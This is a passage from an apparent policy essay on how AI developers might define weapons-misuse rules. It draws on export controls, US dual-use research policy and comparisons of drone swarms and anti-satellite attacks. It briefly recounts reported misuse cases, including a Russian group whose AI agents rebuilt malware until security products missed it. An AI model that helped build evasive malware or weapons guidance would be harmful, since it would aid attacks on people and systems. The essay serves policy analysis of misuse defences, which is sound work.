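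The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters hoped this would reach the companies that sold spyware without making every infected computer a controlled export.

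But security researchers also write code that defeats protections, because they need to show that a flaw is real before someone will repair it. They often exchange the same knowledge that a spyware company needs. When Commerce proposed its version of the control in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Researchers feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer, or even to discuss it with a colleague of another nationality. Later that year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of uncertainty about the rules.

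Commerce did not adopt its proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Commerce issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

Members of the European Union had applied the control much earlier, from the end of 2014, but Italy then gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016. Listing spyware had given the Italian government the power to refuse exports, but it chose not to use that power for over a year. A developer that names a hazard but approves its largest customers without scrutiny would have the same problem.

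The drafters had described a technique that attackers and defenders share, and they repaired the text by exempting particular activities. A policy on swarm software could easily repeat the mistake. Search-and-rescue teams, film crews and attackers may all use similar methods to keep drones in formation, so a definition based on those methods will catch them all. Public comment also proved useful, because researchers found the fault in the American proposal before it became law. A developer can change a classifier overnight without asking anyone, and may learn that its definition is bad only when a robotics laboratory suddenly can't do its work. Showing a draft to some roboticists and drone companies first would delay the change by only a few weeks.

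### When one member can say no

Wassenaar's consensus rule has become a serious obstacle to updating its control lists since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, Russia blocked several additions, and a growing number of states and the EU adopted their own controls. WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one", a coalition without Russia. The analysis behind that report also criticised Wassenaar for holding only one plenary meeting a year, a schedule that would make decisions slow even without vetoes.

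In 2024 several governments, including those of Britain, France, Canada and Japan, introduced similar national controls on technologies such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment without waiting for a new organisation. The United States followed in September with a rule covering the same fields, and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This gave other governments a reason to match the American rule, since their companies would then face less paperwork.

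The European Commission followed in September 2025 with its own update to the EU list. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the Financial Times, described it as the Commission's first step without international consensus since the invasion. Wassenaar members still agree on some changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced new wording for entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. It did not mention drone swarms. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

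These workarounds weaken the argument that lists would give all developers one common standard. An American company would have to choose between Wassenaar's text, the US lists and the EU's. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI would presumably follow China's separate export list. All of these governments design their lists partly to preserve their own advantage. The Munitions List standard, for example, is whether a technology gives the US military a critical advantage, but a technology that gives none might still be very useful to someone planning to attack a stadium.

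Developers could still use a method that like-minded governments have found. A few companies could agree on a definition of swarm misuse and adopt it separately, without waiting for the whole industry. No company could veto the definition, and developers that joined later would start with one that had already been tested.

### Borders, thresholds and published knowledge

Export lists work best on objects with measurable properties. Wassenaar's dual-use list, for example, covers drones designed to fly out of the operator's sight if they can stay up for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in strong gusts. An exporter can check this on a data sheet. Someone who asks a model to fix a drone's control loop may never mention how long the drone can fly, and the same code might run on both a drone that flies for ten minutes and one that flies for two hours.

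The State Department's recent rule on underwater drones shows both the appeal and the drawback of a threshold. From September 2025, the Munitions List covered uncrewed, untethered vessels of more than 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kilograms) that can operate without human interaction for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. The department chose this weight as the smallest that would allow significant weapons use, considering both torpedoes and mines carried as cargo. Companies pointed out that oceanographers and the oil and gas industry used such vessels. In its final rule, the department kept the threshold because a buyer could easily turn a civilian vessel into a weapon, but it added an exemption for certain scientific and commercial activities. In September 2026 it narrowed the control again, effective 19 October.

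The department set a clear limit, heard from the people it affected and corrected the rule within about a year. A developer could likewise set thresholds for its models' measured abilities. For example, it might require extra checks once a model completes a simulated swarm task on more than half of its attempts, then adjust that figure as it learns more. The threshold would apply to the model rather than a customer's drone because the developer can test only the model.

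A more awkward problem is that export rules generally exclude published information, so that scientists can share their work freely. In 2013, the Department of State likewise treated unrestricted basic research as public, even when the government had paid for it. The rules do cover other information as well as goods, and BIS's *Emerging Technologies* defines controlled "technology" to include information necessary for developing, producing or using an item.

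A user might give a model five public papers on formation flight and an open-source autopilot, and ask it to combine them, find the errors and make the result work on a cheap drone. Export controls don't cover those materials because they are public. The model then does work that would otherwise take several engineers, and a list of controlled items has no obvious entry for that work. In the conventional weapons cases Anthropic has described, this kind of help made up most of what users gained.

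US arms rules offer a precedent for controlling help itself, which they call "defense services". The eCFR text on spacecraft counts helping a foreign person analyse a failed launch as such a service, even if the helper uses no controlled technical data. In the 1990s the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and the companies behind them later paid millions of dollars in penalties. The Yemeni cell that returned to Claude Code after its failed rocket test wanted much the same service. Controlling assistance is probably the most useful idea in export law for an AI developer, because it restricts skilled help but not public facts.

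But this rule applies only when the person receiving help is foreign, and controls on releasing information inside the country also generally apply only to foreign nationals. An attack planned in Ohio by an Ohio resident, for example, involves no export. A developer often knows roughly where a customer is but seldom knows the customer's nationality, and for most kinds of misuse nationality shouldn't matter.

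The lists also leave out some weapons that matter greatly to AI developers. In 2025, the Department of State declined a commenter's request to add improvised explosive devices to the Munitions List, partly because people make them from whatever is available and other laws already cover their manufacture and use. The list also excludes chlorine from its chemical agents. Both decisions make sense for a list meant to protect military advantage. But an AI developer has to worry about people with no access to military goods, and an improvised bomb is among the first things they might ask about.

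Developers could still use a new listing to prompt a review. Whenever a major government listed a technology, a named person at the company would have 30 days to report on whether the company's models could help someone develop it and whether its detectors recognised such requests. Removing an item from the list would prompt a similar review but would not automatically loosen any restrictions. The developer would then benefit from government intelligence without adopting decisions that governments made for trade reasons. Drone swarms would have prompted a review before the first modern language models appeared.

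### What catch-all controls add

Governments know that their lists have gaps, so they also use catch-all controls, which cover unlisted goods when the end use or end user is of concern. An ordinary pump may need no licence in most cases but require one if the exporter knows it will go to a chemical weapons plant. US rules of this kind cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological programmes, and military users in certain countries. The EU has similar rules for weapons of mass destruction and for military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

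These controls depend on what the exporter knows. Under US rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the controls by deliberately asking no questions. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for or whose business has no need of it. The government can also tell a company in writing that a particular customer or use requires a licence, which lets officials act on intelligence without publishing it.

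AI developers could adopt much of export-control practice. A reviewer who sees a red flag could ask the customer for an explanation before deciding. Officials could privately warn developers about front companies, for example in cases like the Russian procurement work that Anthropic found among its users. With catch-all rules, developers would not have to define every kind of swarm in advance, since the same code could be acceptable for one customer and not for another.

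Export controls work less well when a developer knows little about its customers. An exporter of machine tools usually has a company name, a delivery address, a contract and weeks to make inquiries, while an AI developer may have an email address, a payment card and a few seconds. The developer could collect more information, but it would have to ask millions of ordinary customers to identify themselves because of a very small number of attackers.

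Some catch-all rules also contain thresholds. The main US rule on missile programmes applies to drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, and to drones of any range if they are meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't cover a small drone that carries explosives for 20 kilometres, although the rules on military users might. Catch-all controls also don't require exporters to test their products for dangerous uses. They would give a developer grounds to stop a suspicious swarm project, but no reason to find out whether its next model could do most of the work of developing a swarm for a buyer who raised no suspicion.

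## The view that policies should name kinds of work, not technologies

Export lists mainly describe goods, but an AI model mostly contributes work, so a developer's policy could name kinds of work instead. For example, it could name help with guiding a weapon to its target, whether the weapon is a drone, a rocket or a torpedo. The developer would also organise its tests and detectors by kind of work. A new kind of weapon might then not need its own category, because its builders would still have to guide it, coordinate it with others or get it past a defence.

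Biologists have the most experience with rules of this sort. For more than twenty years, American scientists and officials have argued about which research on dangerous microbes needs extra checks. They started with a list of experiments, then limited it to certain microbes, and have now dropped that limit.

### From seven experiments to a grid

In 2004 a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. The committee recognised that the techniques behind advances in medicine and farming might also help someone create a new generation of biological weapons. It wanted scientists to review certain experiments before doing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a teaching guide, covers the committee's seven "experiments of concern", which would:

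- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more harmful, or make a harmless one cause disease;
- help a microbe spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

This list doesn't name any microbes. The committee left much of the oversight to scientists. Local biosafety committees would screen proposals, and a new national board would give advice. The government created the board but didn't start regularly reviewing the research it funded until 2012.

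By then two teams had done experiments that closely matched the Fink list. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The national board asked both teams to leave out details that would help others repeat the work, then changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing. These steps came too late to affect the experiments, because the viruses already existed and the papers were written.

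The government announced its new policy on 29 March 2012, the same week that the board reconsidered the papers. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), an official's presentation to research universities, used the H5N1 studies as a case study to explain the policy. Dual-use research of concern is research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. According to HHS, the US health department, the policy identified this research by combining 15 agents and toxins with seven categories of experiment. The categories were close to Fink's, but they included recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, which the Fink list had left out.

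The University of South Florida's *Additional Info*, a page for its researchers, explains that a project needed extra oversight only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment. For example, a study of how the anthrax bacterium might become resistant to an antibiotic would have needed review, because anthrax was one of the 15 agents and creating drug resistance was one of the seven experiments. A project that only compared the genes of anthrax samples would not have needed review, because that kind of experiment was not listed. Nor would a study of the same resistance in a common hospital bacterium, which was not a listed agent.

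A project that met both conditions counted as dual-use research of concern only if reviewers judged that someone could directly misapply its results. But the grid kept their workload small, and a scientist could check the list of agents in a minute. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) also treated the grid as provisional, since one of its two stated aims was to collect information for an updated policy.

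### A virus outside the fifteen

A Canadian team showed how much could fall outside the list. In 2016, researchers at the University of Alberta, led by the virologist David Evans, told the World Health Organization that they had made horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. They wanted a better smallpox vaccine, and a pharmaceutical company was paying for the work. This became public in 2017, and the team published its paper in January 2018.

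Horsepox isn't considered a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared that the work would show others how to recreate smallpox. Evans argued that the risk had existed before the experiment, and another team had already made the much smaller poliovirus in 2002.

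No wording of the American policy could have stopped privately funded work in Canada. But a team in Ohio with a federal grant could have done the same experiment without the review, because horsepox wasn't one of the 15 agents. The policy covered recreating an extinct agent only if that agent was on the list. Smallpox was listed, but the policy didn't cover the horsepox experiment, which could bring someone closer to making smallpox. Officials had chosen the agents mainly for the harm each could do, while the horsepox work was dangerous because of what it taught.

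AI developers often face projects that a policy listing weapons would only partly cover. For example, someone can learn to steer a drone into a moving balloon and then change the target, and the policy will not cover the work with the balloon.

### Dropping the list

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, issued on 6 May 2024, merged three earlier policies and covered far more research. Category 1 kept the grid of agents and outcomes, but with a much longer list of agents. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, a project still had to involve a listed agent and be reasonably likely to produce a listed outcome. Category 2 covered work that could produce a pathogen with pandemic potential, without relying on a fixed list. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2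 Research* describes such a pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause moderate to severe disease or death.

Research institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy and required them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes an agent more dangerous in one of seven ways. NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, had already announced how it would apply the 2024 policy and later rescinded the announcement.

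The replacement took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) describes itself as moving from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bars federal funding for research that is meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes nearly match the seven experiments of 2012, but now apply to any microbe or biological toxin that can cause harm. Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to an independent board, which recommends whether to fund it.

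| Policy | Agents covered | Work covered | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents | Seven kinds of experiment | Review |
| 2024, Category 1 | A much longer list | Listed outcomes | Review |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any that could become a pathogen with pandemic potential | Changes that could produce one | Stricter review |
| 2026 | Any that can cause harm | Seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious | No federal funding |

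Under the 2026 policy, a federally funded repeat of the horsepox work would probably now go to the board, at least if its members considered the virus extinct. The agent no longer has to be on a list, and the definition of serious consequences includes an information hazard, the danger that knowledge itself creates.

The new definition also covers much research that few people fear. In 2025, before the new policy, US funders had paused about 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news article. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, but research on how it resists drugs may well produce a more resistant strain, and the new definition has no list that would exclude such work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules for risky pathogen research, told the reporters that the policy could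 prove too loose or too strict. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objected that the policy defines several categories of research too broadly and that shutting them down would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Much depends on how officials interpret a few phrases. Work has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Two committees could apply the policy honestly and still disagree, since one might read this as one chance in a hundred and the other as one in ten. The policy also gives funding agencies 180 days to explain it in one passage and 120 in another. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list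 of rule changes, still listed the policy under future changes, and NIH was keeping the research it had flagged on hold until it set its own requirements.

### The list that survived

The 2026 policy left another American list in force, the list of select agents. These are microbes and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers with the government and its staff pass security checks. A 2002 law requires health officials choosing agents for the list to consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, whether drugs and vaccines work against it, and the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. The law sets no minimum number of deaths. Like the chemical schedules, the list identifies what people must register and does not include everything dangerous.

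Officials must review the list at least every two years, and they have removed entries. In January 2025 they dropped three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a treatable disease in livestock and people. Researchers had complained for years that the security rules made it hard to test vaccines on large animals. Officials can also add entries quickly. In November 2021 they added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes Covid-19. That entry describes the hybrids by the work that creates them.

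The United States thus lists objects when it regulates what laboratories may keep, and outcomes when it decides what research to fund. This makes sense because an inspector can open a freezer and look for a listed microbe, but has to read a research plan to find out whether someone intends to make a virus spread more easily. AI developers receive plans or fragments of plans, not physical samples, so the research policies are the closer model for them.

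### Three functions in place of a list of weapons

A developer could begin with three functions: guiding a weapon to its target, coordinating an attack, and defeating a defence. Coordinating an attack includes dividing targets among several weapons and timing their arrival. A defence is anything that protects the target, such as radar, jamming or security software. Each function would get its own tests, detectors and specialists.

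Anthropic's four weapons-development cases show how this would change the way a developer sorts misuse.

| Project | Technology | Guiding | Coordinating | Defeating a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket and missiles, Yemen | Missiles | Yes | No | No |
| Explosive drones, Russia | Drones | Yes | Yes | No |
| Torpedo interceptor, China | Naval weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Software against air defences, China | Electronic warfare | No | Yes | Yes |

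A policy that names technologies would need four entries to cover these projects, and the next case might need a fifth. One kind of work, guiding, covers three of the four. Anthropic's November policy already partly takes this approach, since its clause on targeting and fire control names tasks rather than types of weapon.

Security specialists already describe attacks on computers this way, as a series of stages that are much the same whatever the target. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic used such stages to explain how a Russian espionage group worked, from studying its victims and getting in to copying data and keeping its access. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuilt the software until the products couldn't, which is a way of defeating a defence, much as jamming a radar is.

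The same group also stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system worked. Anthropic correctly counted this as a cyber operation, but a detector for guidance work might also have alerted weapons specialists, who would have had a better idea of what the thieves could do with the kit.

### What this approach does well

Functions change more slowly than hardware. If someone puts explosives on a walking robot next year, a developer with a policy category for weapon guidance will already have people who understand the problem and a detector with some chance of recognising it. If the category were for drone swarms instead, the developer would have to decide whether the robot belonged in it.

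Naming functions also fits how people use models, because a user who wants to improve a weapon often asks about a narrow technical fault without mentioning the weapon. A request to reduce a vehicle's miss distance over the last two seconds of flight contains no word from any munitions list, but it clearly concerns guidance. A detector for that function could at least flag the request for review.

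Developers have started to test models by function too. In Anthropic's simulated drone tests, the vehicle and payload tasks measure guidance, and the navigation task is close to a test of defeating defences, since jamming is a common defence against drones. The results are weaker evidence about other platforms, because steering a drone with a camera is very different from steering a torpedo with sonar, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. A developer would therefore need separate tests for the main platforms within each function, so organising by function would save less work.

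### Functions have more innocent uses than weapons do

Few civilians need a missile seeker, but many need software that guides one moving object to another. Engineers use it to dock spacecraft, land rocket boosters on ships and keep a camera drone behind a cyclist. Other functions also have civilian uses. Ambulance services coordinate vehicles, and security testers defeat defences with the owner's permission. A category such as guidance would cover too much legitimate work to be useful unless the developer limited it to weapons, and a reviewer often can't confirm that a request involves a weapon.

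One remedy, borrowed from the 2012 American grid, is to require a second condition. A developer could look for a guidance task together with some sign of a weapon, such as a payload meant to explode or a target trying to get away. In an invented example, 200,000 requests a month involve guiding something to a moving object, and 100 of them come from people building weapons. Of those 100, 60 meet the second condition, as do 1,000 of the other requests. Reviewers then have 1,060 requests to read instead of 200,000, and about one in 18 comes from a real weapons project. But the developer misses the other 40, which probably include those from the users who were most careful about what they revealed. The horsepox work fell outside the grid in the same way, because it met only one of the conditions.

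Dropping the second condition, or making it vaguer, moves the difficulty to the people who apply the rule. American biologists now complain about this. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the vague wording would complicate the rules. A roboticist who can't tell whether an AI developer will treat a project as weapons guidance may go to another company or give up on a useful feature.

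A developer can fairly easily test whether a definition is too vague by having two reviewers separately decide whether the function applies to each of the same 100 requests. If they disagree on 30, the definition isn't ready, and a classifier trained on their decisions would learn to apply it inconsistently.

### Borrowing the checks on judgement

The 2026 research policy supervises judgement in several ways that an AI company could copy. Scientists must state in writing whether their project could produce one of the seven outcomes. The independent board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists answered no. These audits matter because the most damaging mistakes are among the projects that nobody sent for review. A developer could ask customers in a vetted access programme for similar statements, and regularly have specialists examine a random sample of the robotics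 projects that its classifier had passed.

The policy also requires scientists to keep checking whether their project has unexpectedly become one of the banned kinds. If it has, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Projects on an AI platform can also change gradually. The people using an account may spend a month on ordinary flight control before mentioning a target, so a developer that judges each request only once, when it arrives, will miss the change.

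Developers can't copy the board's timetable, which normally allows 90 days to review a project and 30 in urgent cases. A drone company applying for looser safeguards might tolerate that delay, but it is too long for a student whose code has just triggered a detector.

The policy also offers limited help with AI. It bans purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, only when a foreign organisation or country of concern is involved. Otherwise, the rules apply once someone plans to make the agent. Federal officials will form a group to track how AI and biology develop together, but for now they have left oversight of the design stage mostly to others, including the companies whose models can design such agents. The policy does cover toxins, which Anthropic's biology classifiers had mostly not covered.

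Finally, a list of functions can have gaps too. The Fink committee chose its seven experiments carefully, but officials later had to add the recreation of extinct agents. A list made up of guiding, coordinating and defeating a defence would leave out the part of a weapon that does the damage. Aiming a laser at a satellite is guidance, but building a laser powerful enough to harm the satellite is none of the three. A developer would need a fourth function for producing the damage, and the specialists covering it would have to know about explosives as well as beams.

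## How drone swarms, counter-satellite systems and directed energy compare

A technology's name is a useful basis for a misuse policy only if the things it covers are about equally harmful and an AI model would make them easier to build to about the same degree. None of the three names meets these conditions well, and "counter-satellite systems" is the worst fit. Developers will be tempted to use the names anyway, because customers, reviewers and officials already talk about weapons that way.

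Six questions show how the three technologies differ: how bad the worst plausible attack would be, who can get the hardware, how much of the difficulty lies in software or expertise that a model could supply, whether a reviewer can tell civilian work from harmful work, whether the damage is reversible, and whether existing rules already cover the technology.

### Swarms and drones in large numbers

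In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020) distinguishes swarms from "drones en masse", which people steer or program beforehand and which don't adjust to one another on their own.

Operators can manage only so many aircraft, which limits the size of a mass attack. A swarm partly escapes that limit, but it has an extra weakness because a defender can try to break the links between its drones. A swarm is also harder to build. Almost anyone can buy drones and launch them together, but Kallenborn considers making them coordinate a significant technical challenge, particularly for armed groups.

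Many well-known attacks used drones in groups. In January 2018 Syrian rebels sent crude drones against a Russian military base. Kallenborn counted ten in the Modern War Institute's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, while Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, counted 13. Around the same time, attackers used three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Much larger attacks by Iran and Ukraine have since relied on "mass and audacity" rather than drones that adapt to one another, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*.

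Drones that have coordinated in battle have mostly done so in small groups. Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones* credits Israel with the first combat use of a swarm, in May 2021. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, has supplied early swarm software to Ukrainian forces since April 2024. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025, describes a typical mission with three drones. A human marks the area to attack, one drone maps a route to the Russian position, and two others carrying explosives decide which will strike and when. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) reported swarms of three to eight drones, with groups of up to 25 in development.

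Accounts differ on how common this is. The Wall Street Journal called it routine, but in 2026 the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre told AFP that swarms were "in the testing phase". The AFP article, which Kyiv Post published as *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*, also reported that a deputy commander-in-chief called mass deployment possible in the coming years. The Journal and the head of the AI centre could both be right if small teams of drones fly regularly and large swarms are still experiments. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that coordination between drones had not become widespread, partly because engineers have to fit the software to real hardware.

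Russia is moving the same way. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (May 2026), a Ukrainian military expert described Russian attack drones that communicate in flight and change their routes. If the description is accurate, these drones meet Kallenborn's definition of a swarm, although changing a route is much simpler than dividing up targets.

The evidence for armed groups is more limited. The attacks that Kallenborn and Scharre describe took place in 2018 and involved no real coordination. The small Russian team that Anthropic caught in 2026 was trying to build a true swarm, but Anthropic did not report that the team flew one.

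Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads a Ukrainian company that makes drones more autonomous, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped". Autonomy also includes navigating, choosing a target and attacking, all of which a single drone can do. An April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous uncrewed system in combat, and such a system needn't belong to a swarm. This is awkward for a developer that wants a category called "drone swarms", because the name, read literally, covers the farming contractor's eight drones but not a lone drone that finds and kills people without a human decision.

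### The argument that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn applies the label only to swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning they move and select targets without human control.

Kallenborn argues that drone swarms can be scaled up in a way most conventional weapons can't. Most conventional weapons have a practical limit on how many people they can kill, but an attacker can keep adding drones to a swarm until it passes any chosen death threshold for mass destruction. His evidence includes displays by the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He argues that if each of those 2,018 had carried a bomb, they could certainly have caused mass casualties.

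The other part is that a very large swarm would kill civilians and soldiers alike, as a cloud of nerve agent does. As a swarm grows, people can no longer supervise each drone, so the drones have to choose targets themselves. They would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, and a fighting soldier from a wounded one, often with a partial view. Kallenborn doubts that software can do this reliably.

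Classifying these swarms as weapons of mass destruction would have legal effects. The treaties that ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit don't define the term, so they would arguably apply to the swarms. *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) also makes a legal case for the classification. A United Nations definition from the 1940s could cover the swarms, since it includes future weapons with effects comparable to those of atomic, chemical or biological weapons. Kallenborn considers that definition too loose to settle the question, because a biological toxin such as ricin has typically killed one person at a time, which would make a handgun "comparable" too. He cites a study that found 20 definitions of the term in use within the US government alone.

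Intel's light shows are weak evidence for the claim about scale. Drones in a light show usually follow paths that a computer has worked out beforehand, which makes them drones en masse, not a swarm, under Kallenborn's own definition. A better guide to how large a real swarm can become is the US military's test of 103 unarmed microdrones, made public in January 2017, or the three to eight drones that Ukrainian forces were using in combat eight years later.

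Mass killing with drones would also require a lot of hardware. If defenders stop half of the drones and half of the rest kill one person each, an attacker would need 200 armed drones to kill 50 people and 8,000 to kill 2,000. Both rates are invented, and crowded places or larger explosives would change them. Even so, someone would have to buy, arm, store and launch thousands of aircraft without attracting attention, and a model can do very little of that work.

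Scharre made a broader attack on the idea in December 2017, in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by CNAS, the think tank where he worked. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones hunt down activists and politicians, which had just been released by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. As quoted in Mind Matters (2018), Scharre called four of the film's assumptions questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce lethal microdrones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

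Soon afterwards he predicted that armed groups would launch more and larger drone attacks, eventually with real swarms. But he thought the attacks were unlikely to reach a scale that would justify talk of mass destruction. Kallenborn partly agrees. He accepts that the harm depends heavily on defences, that governments could hang nets over likely targets, and that nuclear weapons would remain a more reliable deterrent.

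An AI model mainly affects the last of the four assumptions, because coordination is partly a software problem. Better software makes a coordinated attack easier, but the attacker would still need mass-produced drones and a way past the defences. For a developer, the more realistic danger is probably an attack with tens or hundreds of drones. Such an attack could be one of the worst terrorist attacks in a country's history, even if it killed far fewer people than a pandemic.

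### Four ways to attack a satellite

The Secure World Foundation, a research group that studies space security, counts 13 countries with counter-satellite programmes. Its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* divides their methods into missiles launched from Earth, attack by another spacecraft, electronic warfare, directed energy and cyberattack. It found that armed forces were using only non-destructive methods in current wars.

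Anti-satellite missiles do the most visible damage. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own defunct satellites and created about 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, endangering the crews of the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). Anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces, 2,773 of which are still in orbit. The amount of debris varies widely between tests. China's 2007 test produced more than 3,500 pieces, while an American one in 2008 produced about 175.

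According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, no state has fired an anti-satellite missile at another country's satellite, but more countries could do so than have tested one. A missile defence interceptor uses much the same rocket, sensors and guidance, and a satellite on a predictable path is often an easier target than a warhead surrounded by decoys. A country with advanced missile defences therefore already has most of the technology for an anti-satellite weapon, whereas a small group without rockets would have to acquire nearly all of it.

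Of the ways to attack a satellite, using another spacecraft is the hardest to distinguish from peaceful work. In 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead navigation satellite into an orbit reserved for retired spacecraft, and a satellite that can do this could also tow a working one. In March 2026 a Chinese company launched a servicing satellite with a flexible robotic arm. The United States has no acknowledged programme for orbital weapons, but the Secure World Foundation (2025) concluded that its inspection and servicing tests would allow it to build one quickly. *How the U.S., Russia, and China Aim to Fight* attributes the lack of international rules partly to the difficulty of defining a space weapon.

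Russia has gone further, launching probable prototypes of orbital weapons in five years since 2017, by the Space Force's count. The Space Force also states that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten every satellite in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes serious Russian thinking about denying everyone the use of low orbits in a nuclear conflict. The Space Force has an interest in stressing such threats, since its budget depends on them. Even so, a nuclear explosion in orbit is clearly the worst way to attack satellites, though only a state with nuclear weapons and space rockets could cause one.

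Jamming and spoofing (transmitting a false signal) are far more common. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes satellite navigation jamming as rampant, and CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) names Russia and Iran among the states that jam and spoof on a large scale. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) recounts how Iran spoofed terminals for the satellite internet service Starlink during protests in January 2026, briefly cutting people off. The signal returns when the transmitter stops, but an aircraft or ship that has followed a false position in the meantime may suffer lasting harm.

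A cyberattack can disrupt a satellite service without involving the satellite. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the ground network behind KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. They reached the part used to manage the service and sent legitimate commands to many home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, leaving the modems unable to connect. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

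Viasat found no sign that the attackers harmed the satellite. A factory reset could restore the modems, but the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get people back online sooner. The attack also disrupted 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*. The effects of a single attack can spread far, but the harm in this case was still many times smaller than OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

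Attacks like this no longer require a state. Samson and Brett report 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025, some by volunteer hackers. One volunteer group called for an attack on ICEYE, a Finnish satellite company, but published the address of a European Space Agency website, a basic mistake that a model could easily have helped them avoid.

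### Beams, power and weather

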